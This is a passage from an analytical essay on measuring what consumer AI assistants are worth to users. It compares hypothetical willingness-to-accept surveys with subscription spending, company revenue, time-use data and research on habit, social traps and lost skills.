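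With a $400 cap in both surveys, the mean rises from $98 to about $106, or 9% instead of 27%. Higher values then contribute about $10 billion, less than the $19.5 billion from new users, and the March total is $147 billion. The comparison is imperfect because one mean comes from straight lines and the other from a fitted curve. But it suggests adoption may have driven most of the growth, whereas the published split attributes more of it to higher values. The cap doesn't affect the median, and its rise from $3.39 to $11.48 is still evidence that typical users came to value AI more.

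If the August 2025 usage rate is used as well, most of the remaining growth disappears, and the total would have risen from $133 billion to $147 billion, or about 11%. The published growth rate of almost 50% therefore depends on choices that have little to do with how much people value ChatGPT. The 11% figure isn't the true growth rate either, because the March count misses people who took up AI after November 2025.

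Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the pattern reversed after March 2026, when new users produced the growth. With the same cap throughout, new users may have been the main source of growth in both periods. The July 2026 total of $183 billion relies on a survey estimate of the number of users, so a change in how researchers count them could look like growth too.

### What to publish with the total

Readers can judge a total more easily if they see both the median and the mean. From the mean alone, they could easily think that a typical user would want more than $100 to go a month without AI. The cap should appear next to the mean, along with results for at least one lower cap. Lewis and colleagues recommend routinely showing results from several methods, which for the AI surveys would take only a few lines of a spreadsheet.

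The paper gives no confidence interval for either figure. If equal numbers of users saw each offer, an approximate calculation from the fitted curve gives a range of $9 to $15 for the median and $112 to $137 for the mean, which implies a total of about $155 to $190 billion. These ranges account only for sampling error and treat the curve, the cap and the number of users as fixed, so the range for the total is much narrower than the $89 to $279 billion that results from changing the cap.

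The user count needs an age range, a date and a definition, such as "Americans aged 18 to 64 who had used generative AI by November 2025". Researchers should also publish how many people saw each offer and how many refused it. Lewis and colleagues tried to reconstruct the data behind 86 published valuation studies and succeeded for only 46, mainly because the others didn't include the number of people shown each price. The AI paper shows the March 2026 shares only as points on a chart. With a seven-row table, anyone could recompute the mean with a different cap and check whether 12% or 17.5% of users turned down $500.

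## Checking stated values against spending and use

According to the curve fitted to the March 2026 survey, about 44% of American AI users, or 51 million people, would turn down $20 to go without AI for a month. Far fewer pay $20 a month for a subscription. These facts are consistent because survey respondents were considering the loss of every assistant, whereas subscribers are paying for an improvement on free ones.

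### Who pays

Egan and colleagues searched card records from January 2021 to April 2026 for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes Grok. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of these companies, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic. Nearly all of those who paid had a basic plan costing $30 a month or less. Michigan Public (2026) reports a similar share from Bank of America's customer records, with about 3% of households paying in February 2026. If 2.9% of America's roughly 267 million adults pay $20 a month, they spend about $1.9 billion a year.

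*Who Pays for AI?*, by Nikhil Datta, Peter John Lambert and Patrick Schneider, uses anonymised bank and card transactions from Britain. According to the University of Warwick's summary, *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026), about one adult in twenty pays for an AI tool, and the number of subscribers roughly doubles each year. With some 2.75 million subscribers, £1 billion a year is about £30 a month each, so a fair number probably have an expensive plan or more than one subscription.

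British people may not be more willing to pay than Americans. Datta and colleagues include an estimate of subscriptions bought through app stores, which can appear on a card statement as a payment to Apple or Google. If the American records miss some of these subscriptions, the American figure of 2.9% is too low.

Spending on AI matches the survey answers in some ways. Men asked for more money than women to give up AI, and British men are 27% more likely than British women to subscribe. People who used AI for work also asked for more, and in Britain 16% of people in office-based jobs such as academia and IT subscribe, compared with 2.5% of nurses and midwives.

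Survey answers and spending agree less well on age and income. Older users asked for more in the survey, but Britons under 30 are five times as likely to pay as those over 60. This may be because the card studies include the many older people who never use AI, whereas the survey compared people who used it equally often. Income made no clear difference to the survey answers, but Egan and colleagues found that people with incomes above $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay for AI as those with incomes below $50,000, presumably because richer people can spare $20 more easily.

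### What a subscription buys

Suppose free assistants are worth *F* a month to a user, and assistants with a subscription are worth *S*. She subscribes if the improvement, *S* − *F*, is more than the fee, *p*. To give up AI altogether, she would want *F* or *S* − *p*, whichever is larger. If *F* is $60, *S* is $75 and the fee is $20, she won't subscribe, because the improvement is worth only $15. But she would want $60 to quit. Card records show whether *S* − *F* is larger than the fee, but almost nothing about *F*.

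Paying for an assistant brings only a small improvement because the free versions are good. In the Michigan Public story, a woman who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini says that free AI is good enough for most people. A user who reaches the free limit on one assistant can also switch to another.

Some people have no reason to pay because their employer already does, and neither card study counts those licences. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Among them, 7% of ChatGPT users and 20% of Copilot users had a plan that their work or school paid for. Payments would also fall short of the amounts people say they would accept to give up AI assistants, because people are usually willing to pay less for something than they would accept to give it up.

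Egan and colleagues find that consumers are highly sensitive to the price of paid plans, which limits how much surplus those plans can create. In a simple logit model where few people subscribe, the average surplus per subscriber is roughly

*p* / *ε*

Here *ε* is the percentage of subscribers who leave when the price rises by 1%. If every provider raised its price by 10% and 30% of subscribers left, *ε* would be 3, and a $20 plan would be worth about $6.70 a month more than its price to the average subscriber. Across 7.7 million subscribers, that is around $600 million a year. The 3 is only an illustration, and Egan and colleagues use a richer model in which one person may want several services. If the survey total of $172 billion is anywhere near right, almost all of it must come from what people can get free.

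### Switching between assistants

Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of AI subscribers are still paying a year later. Lisa (2026) reports in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* that the median business software company keeps 91% of its revenue from existing customers each year, but notes that the two markets aren't directly comparable.

PNC, an American bank, was more positive. It found that the average AI subscription lasts seven months and took this as a sign of lasting value, according to CBS News. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because if the same share of subscribers cancels every month, an average of seven months means about 16% remain after a year.

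Customers who cancel a subscription may still use AI, since they can move to a rival or a free version. Egan and colleagues found that switching increased around major model releases. In Britain, Claude's share of consumer subscription spending rose from 7% to 29% between December 2025 and July 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 74% to 53%. Part of Claude's growth came from expensive plans. The New Consumer (2026) describes a similar pattern in American card data, where Claude has far fewer paying users than ChatGPT but earns much more from each.

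Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude might like AI in general, or might find each more useful alongside the other. Egan and colleagues separate these explanations by following the same people's purchases over time. They find that people who value one provider's product tend to value another's too, and that a second service is worth less to someone who already has one. This supports the survey's choice to ask about all AI tools at once.

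In Zou's survey, about 43% of users chose different assistants for different tasks. Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of all users, but for a third of those who used AI for coding. A programmer might therefore miss Claude a lot even if the average user could easily replace it.

Competition also keeps prices down. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* describes a round of cuts in 2026 in which Google lowered the price of its most expensive plan from $250 to $200 a month. When rivals undercut each other, the price of a plan is a poor guide to how much people would miss AI.

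### What low payment counts against

The highest survey answers are the hardest to reconcile with what people pay. In March 2026, 12% of respondents refused $500 to give up AI assistants for a month, which would be about 14 million users nationwide. Only about 7.7 million Americans pay for AI themselves. Even if all of them would refuse $500, another 6 million people would have to value free assistants at more than $500 a month but value the paid version at less than $20 a month more than the free one.

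People can value a month of AI use highly without paying for more, because the last few questions of the month may be worth little to them. But people who depend heavily on a tool should often reach its usage limits, so more of them ought to pay. Employer licences may explain some of the gap between stated values and spending. Some respondents probably also refused $500 because it was only a survey, and such refusals have a large effect on the national total.

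Payments also suggest that most users put a low value on getting something better than the free version. About 56% of adults under 65 use generative AI, so if 2.9% of consumers pay, only about 5% of users do. For most of the rest, better models and higher limits aren't worth the fee. (Free versions have improved too, so better models could still explain why valuations rose.)

The survey's mean WTA of $124.50 isn't a reliable guide to what companies could charge. If they ended free access, more people would subscribe, but the mean doesn't imply that many would buy a $100 plan.

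### Too many subscribers in the sample

In the March 2026 survey, 25.5% of users had a paid subscription, about five times the 5% that the card data imply. Employer licences explain only part of the difference. In Zou's survey, 79% of ChatGPT's paying users paid for it themselves. If the same share did in March, about 20% of the sample were paying for their own subscriptions.

Zou also recruited on Prolific, and weighted the answers to match the age and education of American AI users. Even then, 25% of ChatGPT users said they paid for it personally. Age and education therefore don't explain the difference, and Prolific members may be keener on AI than other people of the same age and education.

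Card records probably also miss some subscribers. About 8.5% of OpenAI's weekly users worldwide pay, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, and the share is probably higher in rich countries. The true share for American users may be between 5% and 20%.

Having too many subscribers in the sample has little effect on the results by itself, because a subscription adds only $2.90 to the median once the researchers allow for how people use AI. But a sample with too many subscribers probably also has too many heavy users, which matters more. If the regular users, who made up 44% of the sample, would want $200 on average to quit and everyone else would want $65, the mean would be roughly the published one. If only 30% of American AI users are regular users, the mean falls to about $106 and the national total falls from $172 billion to $146 billion.

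### Surplus and revenue

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate with $14.2 billion, which they describe as the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025. They treat the revenue figure as an upper bound on American revenue and conclude that users receive most of the gains from AI.

The $14.2 billion is a July 2025 forecast of worldwide spending on generative AI models, from a press release by the research firm Gartner (2025). Gartner doesn't limit it to those four companies or to consumers, and its analyst discusses it as spending by organisations. A year later, Gartner (2026) put the 2025 total at about $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026.

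An earlier comparison shows that the figure isn't a safe upper bound. In the newspaper article that Marginal Revolution quotes, Collis and Brynjolfsson put the same four companies' American revenue from generative AI at roughly $7 billion in 2024. Gartner's worldwide figure for that year is lower, at $5.7 billion, so the two must cover different kinds of sales.

Even so, $14.2 billion may be roughly right for worldwide consumer revenue. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). 孙 reports that this was 2.6 times as much as a year earlier, which implies revenue of about $15 billion a year in late 2025. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions supplied 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% in early 2026. At those shares, consumers were paying OpenAI roughly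 $9 billion to $12 billion a year.

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and about a fifth of its sales are to consumers. That adds around $1 billion in consumer spending, not counting Google and Microsoft.

Adding up total revenues, including business sales, would be riskier because AI companies record sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

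The $172 billion American surplus is better compared with American consumer spending, which US card data suggest is about $1.9 billion a year. If Americans spent as much per adult as the British, the total would be roughly $6 billion. The surplus is then about 30 to 90 times consumer spending, compared with 12 times in the original comparison.

Users very probably gain much more than they pay, even at much lower valuations. With a $200 cap, the surplus is $89 billion. If hypothetical bias had also tripled the answers, about $30 billion would remain, still five times the higher spending estimate. The exact ratio of gains to spending is too uncertain to quote.

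Revenue also leaves out costs. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 孙. Some of the spending goes into research and future models, but investors are also paying for part of what users enjoy today. An estimate of the net gain to society would have to account for those losses.

### Time saved at home

How people spend their time offers a check that doesn't depend on payments. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024 to learn what changed when a household started using ChatGPT.

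Comparing users with non-users could mislead, because someone might take up ChatGPT when she starts a course or loses her job. Blank and colleagues therefore used browsing data from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict who would adopt it. They scored each household by how much time it spent on websites that do things a chatbot can do. A household one standard deviation higher on this score was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. They used this predicted difference in adoption to estimate ChatGPT's effect.

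Adopting ChatGPT increased leisure browsing by about 150 log points, or a factor of about four and a half. Time on productive tasks, such as education and job searches, didn't change, even counting time spent in ChatGPT. Households mostly used ChatGPT for productive tasks, judging by the sites they visited just before and after using it.

The researchers conclude that ChatGPT made those tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. They inferred this from a model of how households divide their time, because they could see how long people browsed but not how much they got done. They calibrated the model by using changes in rainfall to estimate how leisure and productive browsing normally change when total browsing rises. They then calculated how much more efficient productive tasks must have become to explain adopters' behavior.

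The data therefore don't show saved hours directly. If leisure browsing rose and productive browsing stayed the same, the extra time must have come from something the software didn't record, such as phone use or activities away from screens. The method also assumes that, after the researchers' adjustments, browsing in 2021 affected later leisure only through ChatGPT. But a household that did schoolwork online during the pandemic that year might have returned to leisure browsing anyway. The gains are also much larger than the 25% to 56% that Blank and colleagues cite from workplace studies, although they point out that people are often novices at the tasks they do at home.

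Converting the time AI saves into money gives rough amounts of the same order of magnitude as the survey's mean. Suppose a user spends four hours a month on these tasks and values an hour at $20. Without AI, the same tasks would take her another 3 to 7 hours, worth $61 to $141. But she would probably skip some of them, so her loss would be smaller.

### Bans and outages

A ban or an outage takes AI away from people who never agreed to give it up. In spring 2023, Italy's data-protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The block lasted about as long as the month in the survey question, but Italians lost only ChatGPT rather than all AI assistants. They could also get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. ChatGPT was also far less capable then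 than today's assistants are.

A ban doesn't directly show how much money people would accept to give up an AI assistant, because they can't refuse it. Researchers can instead look at what people did to avoid the ban. Someone who paid $10 for a month of VPN access solely to reach ChatGPT must have valued that month at $10 or more. Researchers could also compare how much work people completed in the affected country and elsewhere, before and during the ban.

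Most outages last only hours, so people can put off a task until the service returns. Multiplying the loss from an hour's outage by the number of hours in a month would therefore understate the loss from a month without the service. Outages are more useful for studying substitution. If ChatGPT fails and visits to Gemini jump, many users evidently have a replacement ready. A failure of several assistants at once would more closely match the loss described in the survey question.

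### Bids for subscriptions

Real bids for AI subscriptions would show how much of the gap between payments and survey answers comes from asking hypothetical questions. *PRISM-X* doesn't settle this, because it calls the prices people gave hypothetical, although its instructions described a purchase at cost. Participants also talked for only a few minutes to the assistants, which were built mostly on a small Llama model from Meta, and someone who already uses ChatGPT for free has little reason to pay for an assistant like that.

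Zou's survey shows that hypothetical prices can be implausible. Zou estimates that users would pay $11.20 a month to stop people reviewing their conversations, nearly the same as the $11.48 that the median user wanted in March to give up AI altogether. Keeping an assistant private can hardly be worth as much as having one, though the two figures come from different people and different kinds of question. Zou's estimate also leaves out choices in which people rejected both plans on offer, and those people may have cared less about either the assistant or its privacy terms.

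Researchers could offer people either a month's subscription or a sum of cash, vary the sum at random, and give them whichever they chose. This would involve real money but no monitoring, and it would measure how much more people value the paid version than the free one. Researchers could also ask the same people how much money they would want for giving up all AI tools, and compare the two amounts to see how much of AI's stated value comes from free access.

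The table below treats each kind of evidence as a guide to what AI is worth in total to its users.

| Evidence | What it measures | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical WTA surveys | Losing all AI tools for a month | Uncertain, but too high if people refuse large offers insincerely |
| Card and bank payments | Whether a paid plan is worth its price when free versions exist | Too low, because they miss the value of free use and employer licences |
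| Cancellations and switching | How much people prefer one provider to its rivals | Too low, because people can still use other assistants |
| Company revenue | What companies collect from customers and advertisers | Too low for the value to users, though worldwide and business sales can inflate it |
| Home browsing | Changes in time use, from which a model infers efficiency | Uncertain: it misses phones, but pricing every saved hour overstates the gain |
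| Bans and outages | A sudden loss, usually of one service | Usually too low, because people switch, wait or get round the block |
| Real bids for a subscription | What a paid plan adds to free assistants | Too low, because people keep free access |

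## When a high price to quit is not a benefit

Suppose a researcher pays AI users to quit for a month, checks that they do, and finds that the average user wants $125 to do it. Even if that figure is accurate, it could overstate how much AI improves their lives. A smoker may want a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes and also wish she had never started. Her price depends on how bad that month would be, and it would be bad partly because she smokes.

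People may keep using a digital service out of habit, or because they misjudge what life without it would be like. They may dread being the only person to leave, or have lost the skills and alternatives they used to rely on. Most of the experiments on habit and on being left out concern social media, so applying them to AI takes some care.

### A month without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of whether people misjudge what a service is worth to them. The researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users through ads on the site and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. Among the 61% who wanted less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and compared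 them with the rest of that 61%.

People who left Facebook for four weeks spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of survey answers, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Afterwards, they valued Facebook less than the comparison group did and continued to use it much less.

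The lower value has two possible explanations. People may have learned that life without Facebook was easier than they expected, which would mean their original price was too high. Or their habit may have faded, in which case the original price may have accurately reflected how unpleasant the first month would be, but later months would be less unpleasant. Either way, multiplying the first month's price by twelve overstates the value for a year.

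People's prices for giving up Facebook fell by only a small fraction, though, so it kept most of its value. The experiment also left out everyone who wanted more than $102, so it provides little evidence about the people who raise the mean most. And a rise in well-being doesn't prove that people were wrong to ask for money. Someone may use Facebook to follow the news or keep up with a cousin abroad, even if it doesn't make her any happier.

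The $100 may be too high because people who respond to Facebook ads tend to be active users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used a broader sample of Facebook users in 2022 and found an American median of $49 a month (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*).

Nobody seems to have asked AI users for their price to quit both before and after a month without AI. The first price may be too high for some, who would find that a search engine does most of what they need, and too low for others, who would discover how many small tasks they had stopped doing for themselves.

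### Using more than one means to

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) distinguish two parts of addiction. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person use it more later. A self-control problem means that a person plans to use something less but doesn't follow through. They measured both in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time.

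To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave some participants an optional tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day. 89% used it, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, although it only limited their own use, which they could have cut without it.

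Allcott and colleagues combine these results in a model and attribute 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers estimate that they cost users $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for America's 254 million social media users.

That is small compared with what people say social media is worth to them. Over four weeks the cost comes to about $6, while the median American wanted $49 or $100, depending on the sample, to stay off Facebook. Allcott and colleagues point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. YouGov's (2026) June survey of British adults fits this view. About 52% wanted to spend less time on social media, but only 6% wanted to stop entirely.

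Self-control problems can also push a stated price in either direction. Someone who imagines being tempted on the third evening may ask for more, while someone who has been meaning to cut down may ask for very little because the deal would hold her to her plan. The AI surveys ask about a month that starts the next morning, and people often find it easier to resolve to give something up tomorrow than tonight. *Digital Addiction* (2021) also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so many wouldn't take them into account at all when naming a price.

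There is little evidence that AI users have the same difficulty. King's College London reports that 42% of British adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limited their use of AI, but mainly because they worried about privacy and security. Many uses of a chatbot also end once the user has an answer, whereas a video feed never runs out. AI companions may be more like social media in this respect, but that is a guess until someone runs a similar experiment with them.

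### Quitting alone and quitting together

A student who would be glad to see TikTok disappear may still want money to leave it while all her friends stay. To measure this difference, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, surveyed American college students in the summer of 2023, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked each user to value four weeks without the app in three situations.

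In the first scenario, the student would leave alone while everyone else at the university stayed, which is the usual WTA question. In the second, the researchers would already have asked all the other participating students to deactivate for payment, leaving far fewer students on the app. In the third, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all the participants, including that student, would leave together. The researchers promised to pay the others whatever was needed to compensate them, so the student didn't have to worry about making them worse off.

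A student who liked the idea of everyone leaving then chose between that outcome and keeping the app while receiving a sum of money. If she turned down $40 so that everyone would leave, the app's existence made her worse off by more than $40, in her own estimation.

| Situation | Average value of four weeks of TikTok | Average value of four weeks of Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves alone | $55 | $47 |
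| The user leaves after the researchers have asked everyone else to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence. Non-users would pay more, an average of $65 to remove TikTok and $39 to remove Instagram.

A little algebra shows how someone can want $55 to quit an app that makes her worse off. Measure everything against a campus where nobody has TikTok, and call that zero. Let *U* be how well off a student is when she and everyone else use TikTok, and *N* how well off she is when everyone else uses it and she doesn't. The usual survey question measures

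WTA = *U* − *N*

while the benefit of having TikTok on campus at all is just *U*. The experiment puts *U* at −$24 and *U* − *N* at $55, which makes *N* equal to −$79. TikTok costs the average user $24, but being the only one without it would cost her $79, so she stays. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

The $39 in the middle row is harder to explain. Students still wanted to be on TikTok when few of their classmates were, and the researchers suggest that some may enjoy being among the few with access. If so, an agreement to leave together would be hard to keep, because each student would be tempted to go back.

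To check whether students would vote against any app because they dislike technology companies, the researchers put the same questions to 272 users of map apps. These users valued the apps positively even when everyone would lose them, and only 5% said they would rather live in a world without them. The researchers also asked social media users who preferred a world without their app why they still used it. Among these, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users mentioned a fear of missing out. For TikTok, 33% mentioned addiction, so habit and social pressure can affect the same people.

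### How far to trust the trap

The collective departure never took place because the researchers didn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. They acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception. Students in the Instagram and maps experiments put the chance of reaching the target at about 45%. A student who thought it impossible could answer the third question however she liked, so her answer would be an opinion about TikTok rather than a price. But students who thought the plan more likely to happen gave values that were at least as negative, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result.

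The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. When TikTok users were asked whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% said yes, but 60% gave it a negative value when money was involved. Among Instagram users, more preferred a world without the app (57%) than gave it a negative value (46%). The median Instagram user valued the app's existence at plus $10.

The three questions also used different scales. Answers to the first two could go no lower than zero, because anyone who wants to leave alone can do so for free, while answers to the third could go down to −$200. But even if everyone who would have left for nothing had valued the app at −$210, the average price for leaving alone would still be $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, so the different scales can't explain why the values turned negative.

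People who agree to a deactivation study are probably less attached to the app than those who refuse. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% would still have preferred a world without Instagram. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) accept in a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that college students don't represent all users and that the effect is probably a different size in other groups. A retired person who uses Facebook to see photos of her grandchildren may feel no such pressure.

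In January 2025, a law was about to ban TikTok in the United States, which made it much easier to imagine users leaving an app together. In the days before the Supreme Court heard the case, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 for *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*. They asked how much each person would need to be paid to give up one other app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat) for four weeks if TikTok stayed, if the government banned TikTok, or if only the respondent had to leave TikTok.

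Each figure in the table is the percentage of people who valued the other app more in the first situation than in the second, minus the percentage who valued it less.

| Other app | Leaving TikTok alone, compared with keeping it | A TikTok ban, compared with no ban | A TikTok ban, compared with leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 13.9 points | 48.1 points | 25.0 points |
| YouTube | 24.4 points | 41.8 points | 16.0 points |
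| Snapchat | About zero | 14.8 points | 15.5 points |

Snapchat shows the difference most clearly. It was no replacement for someone who quit TikTok by herself, because her friends would still be on TikTok. If everyone had to quit, her friends might move to Snapchat, which would make it more useful to her. In a separate survey by the researchers, people expected friends to matter most for Snapchat and video creators to matter most for YouTube.

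Respondents put the chance of a ban at 46%, only slightly higher than the students' estimate for the campus experiment. But this time the decision was up to the government, and TikTok did shut down, for about 14 hours. The study suggests that losing a service can hurt less when others lose it too. It doesn't confirm that users would be better off without TikTok, because it priced the other apps and not TikTok itself.

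Changes in how people spend their time fit this. More than 800 University of Chicago students joined a challenge to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut from those two apps, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. Earlier studies of people who quit alone found increases of about 1 to 4 minutes. The challenge had no control group, so other changes during those two weeks may explain some of the difference.

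### Classmates who use AI

A chatbot can create a trap, as a social network can, because people often use AI in competition with others. Suppose it saves a student time worth $10 a month and improves her marks relative to her classmates', which is worth another $30 to her. She would want $40 to give it up alone. If the whole class gave it up, nobody's rank would change much, and she would lose only the $10. If she also lost $15 worth of learning by using AI, the whole class giving it up would leave her $5 better off.

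The closest evidence is in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), for which Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Each parent gave a price for four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The payments were real for some participants. The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share using AI, or by about $11 (more than 60%) from the lowest share to the highest.

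In follow-up experiments, the researchers checked whether parents took other families' use of AI as a sign that it was good. The share of other users had little effect on what parents thought of AI's quality.

The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which school students who had unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. These parents went from expecting AI to improve reasoning skills to expecting it to harm those skills, yet they were willing to pay just as much as before. However, 57% of them said they would prefer a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

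This is good evidence of social pressure, but it doesn't show that AI makes families worse off overall. The researchers didn't ask what parents would pay for every student to stop, so there is no figure to compare with TikTok's −$24. The subscription would go to a child, and it adds only premium features to what free assistants already offer. Parents' explanations are also mixed. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, 20% of those who supported a ban but still allowed AI said they feared their child would fall behind, while more than 70% said AI would help in the short run.

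The evidence among students is thinner. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an American liberal arts college, students thought on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Groups of students that used it more gave higher estimates. Students might use AI because they think everyone else does, or they might assume others are like them and their friends.

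The same argument is plausible for colleagues at work but largely untested. A consultant whose rivals write proposals in half the time may feel she can't stop using AI, and the price she gives would then include what she would lose if clients went to them. But unlike the student's marks, faster proposals can benefit someone else, such as a client who gets a cheaper service, so the technology could still be useful even if her own surplus fell.

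### When the alternatives get worse

A person's price to quit can also rise because she has become worse at working without AI. Suppose a report takes an hour to write without AI and 20 minutes with it. A new user who had to give up AI would lose 40 minutes on each report. After two years of leaving the writing to AI, she might need 90 minutes to write one herself. Quitting would then lose her 70 minutes per report, so she would want more money to do it, even though AI still saves her only 40 minutes compared with never having had it.

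In the algebra above, *N* has fallen and *U* has stayed the same. Here *N* fell because of her own lack of practice, not because of other people's choices. If her skills came back after a few weeks, most of the extra loss would come in the first month and shouldn't be multiplied by twelve.

Several experiments have tested what people can do after AI is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either with an AI assistant or without one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

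That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant with AI could pass this test by asking for the answers. In a second experiment with 585 people, they based exclusions on a test given before the AI was available. The gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

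Most people in the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the poorer results.

These effects appeared after about ten minutes of using AI, which is too short for anyone to forget how fractions work. Some of the gap may exist because the control group had just practised on 11 or 12 problems and the others had not. Participants also got the same pay whether or not they solved anything, so some may have seen no reason to go back to working by hand. Researchers would have to follow people for much longer to find out whether years of use erode skills.

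Nobody has yet linked such losses of skill to the price people ask to give up AI. Fading skills could partly explain why the median valuation of AI rose between July 2025 and March 2026, but so could better models or more frequent use. A survey could begin to separate these explanations by giving users a short task to do without AI and comparing their results with the sums they ask for. People who were always weak at the task might also value AI more, so it would be best to test the same people again a year later.

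Other people's help can get worse too. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), researchers interviewed 17 students about seeking help. Thirteen said that requests to classmates now often led back to AI, whether or not they used it themselves. One said that when a classmate asked a question, "I would ChatGPT it and give it back." A student who gave up AI would lose her assistant, and her friends' help would be less useful than it was in 2021. If the whole class gave it up, her friends might start answering questions themselves again, much as Snapchat would become more useful if everyone left TikTok.

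Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 American users of AI chatbots in January 2025. A third had felt they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking things through, and half had felt lazy. The survey recorded feelings and did not measure whether users had lost skills, and people have long said the same about calculators and satellite navigation.

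### Attachment to a particular model

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Some thought of GPT-4o as a friend. People who feel this way might want a lot of money to give up a model, even if a rival could do all the same tasks.

Whether that price reflects a benefit depends on the person. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions*, based on a 2026 survey, one respondent who lived in isolation because of poor health called AI just a technology product but added, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." The company may be worth the full price to that person. Someone else may have stopped calling friends because the chatbot was easier to talk to. Her price would be high partly because those friendships had faded, which is the same problem as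 the report writer's lost practice.

Attachment to one model probably has little effect on the overall results of the AI surveys, since valuations were similar across the main assistants. It may matter more among the few users who would refuse any offer and who raise the mean. Researchers could test this by asking users for two prices, one for losing their favourite model while keeping its rivals and one for losing them all. If the two prices are nearly the same, the user is probably attached to that model in particular.

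### A world without chatbots

The simplest way to look for a trap is to ask people whether they would rather AI didn't exist. According to TechRadar's *It's not just you*, YouGov found in 2026 that 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, and another 22% were undecided. Among people aged 18 to 24, 55% would get rid of it.

These figures look similar to those for TikTok and Instagram, but they include people who never use AI. Young adults use AI more than most people, so some of the 55% are probably users, but the poll doesn't show how many or why they keep using it. Some of them may find AI very useful and still want to abolish it because of its effects on jobs, artists or the electricity supply. The poll therefore can't show how many users are in a trap.

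A King's College London survey of 2,000 people in April 2026 has a similar limitation. 48% of British respondents said they would rather avoid AI, while 43% expected to use it in future. This doesn't establish that many people use AI against their will, because the percentages add up to less than 100 and the two groups may not overlap at all.

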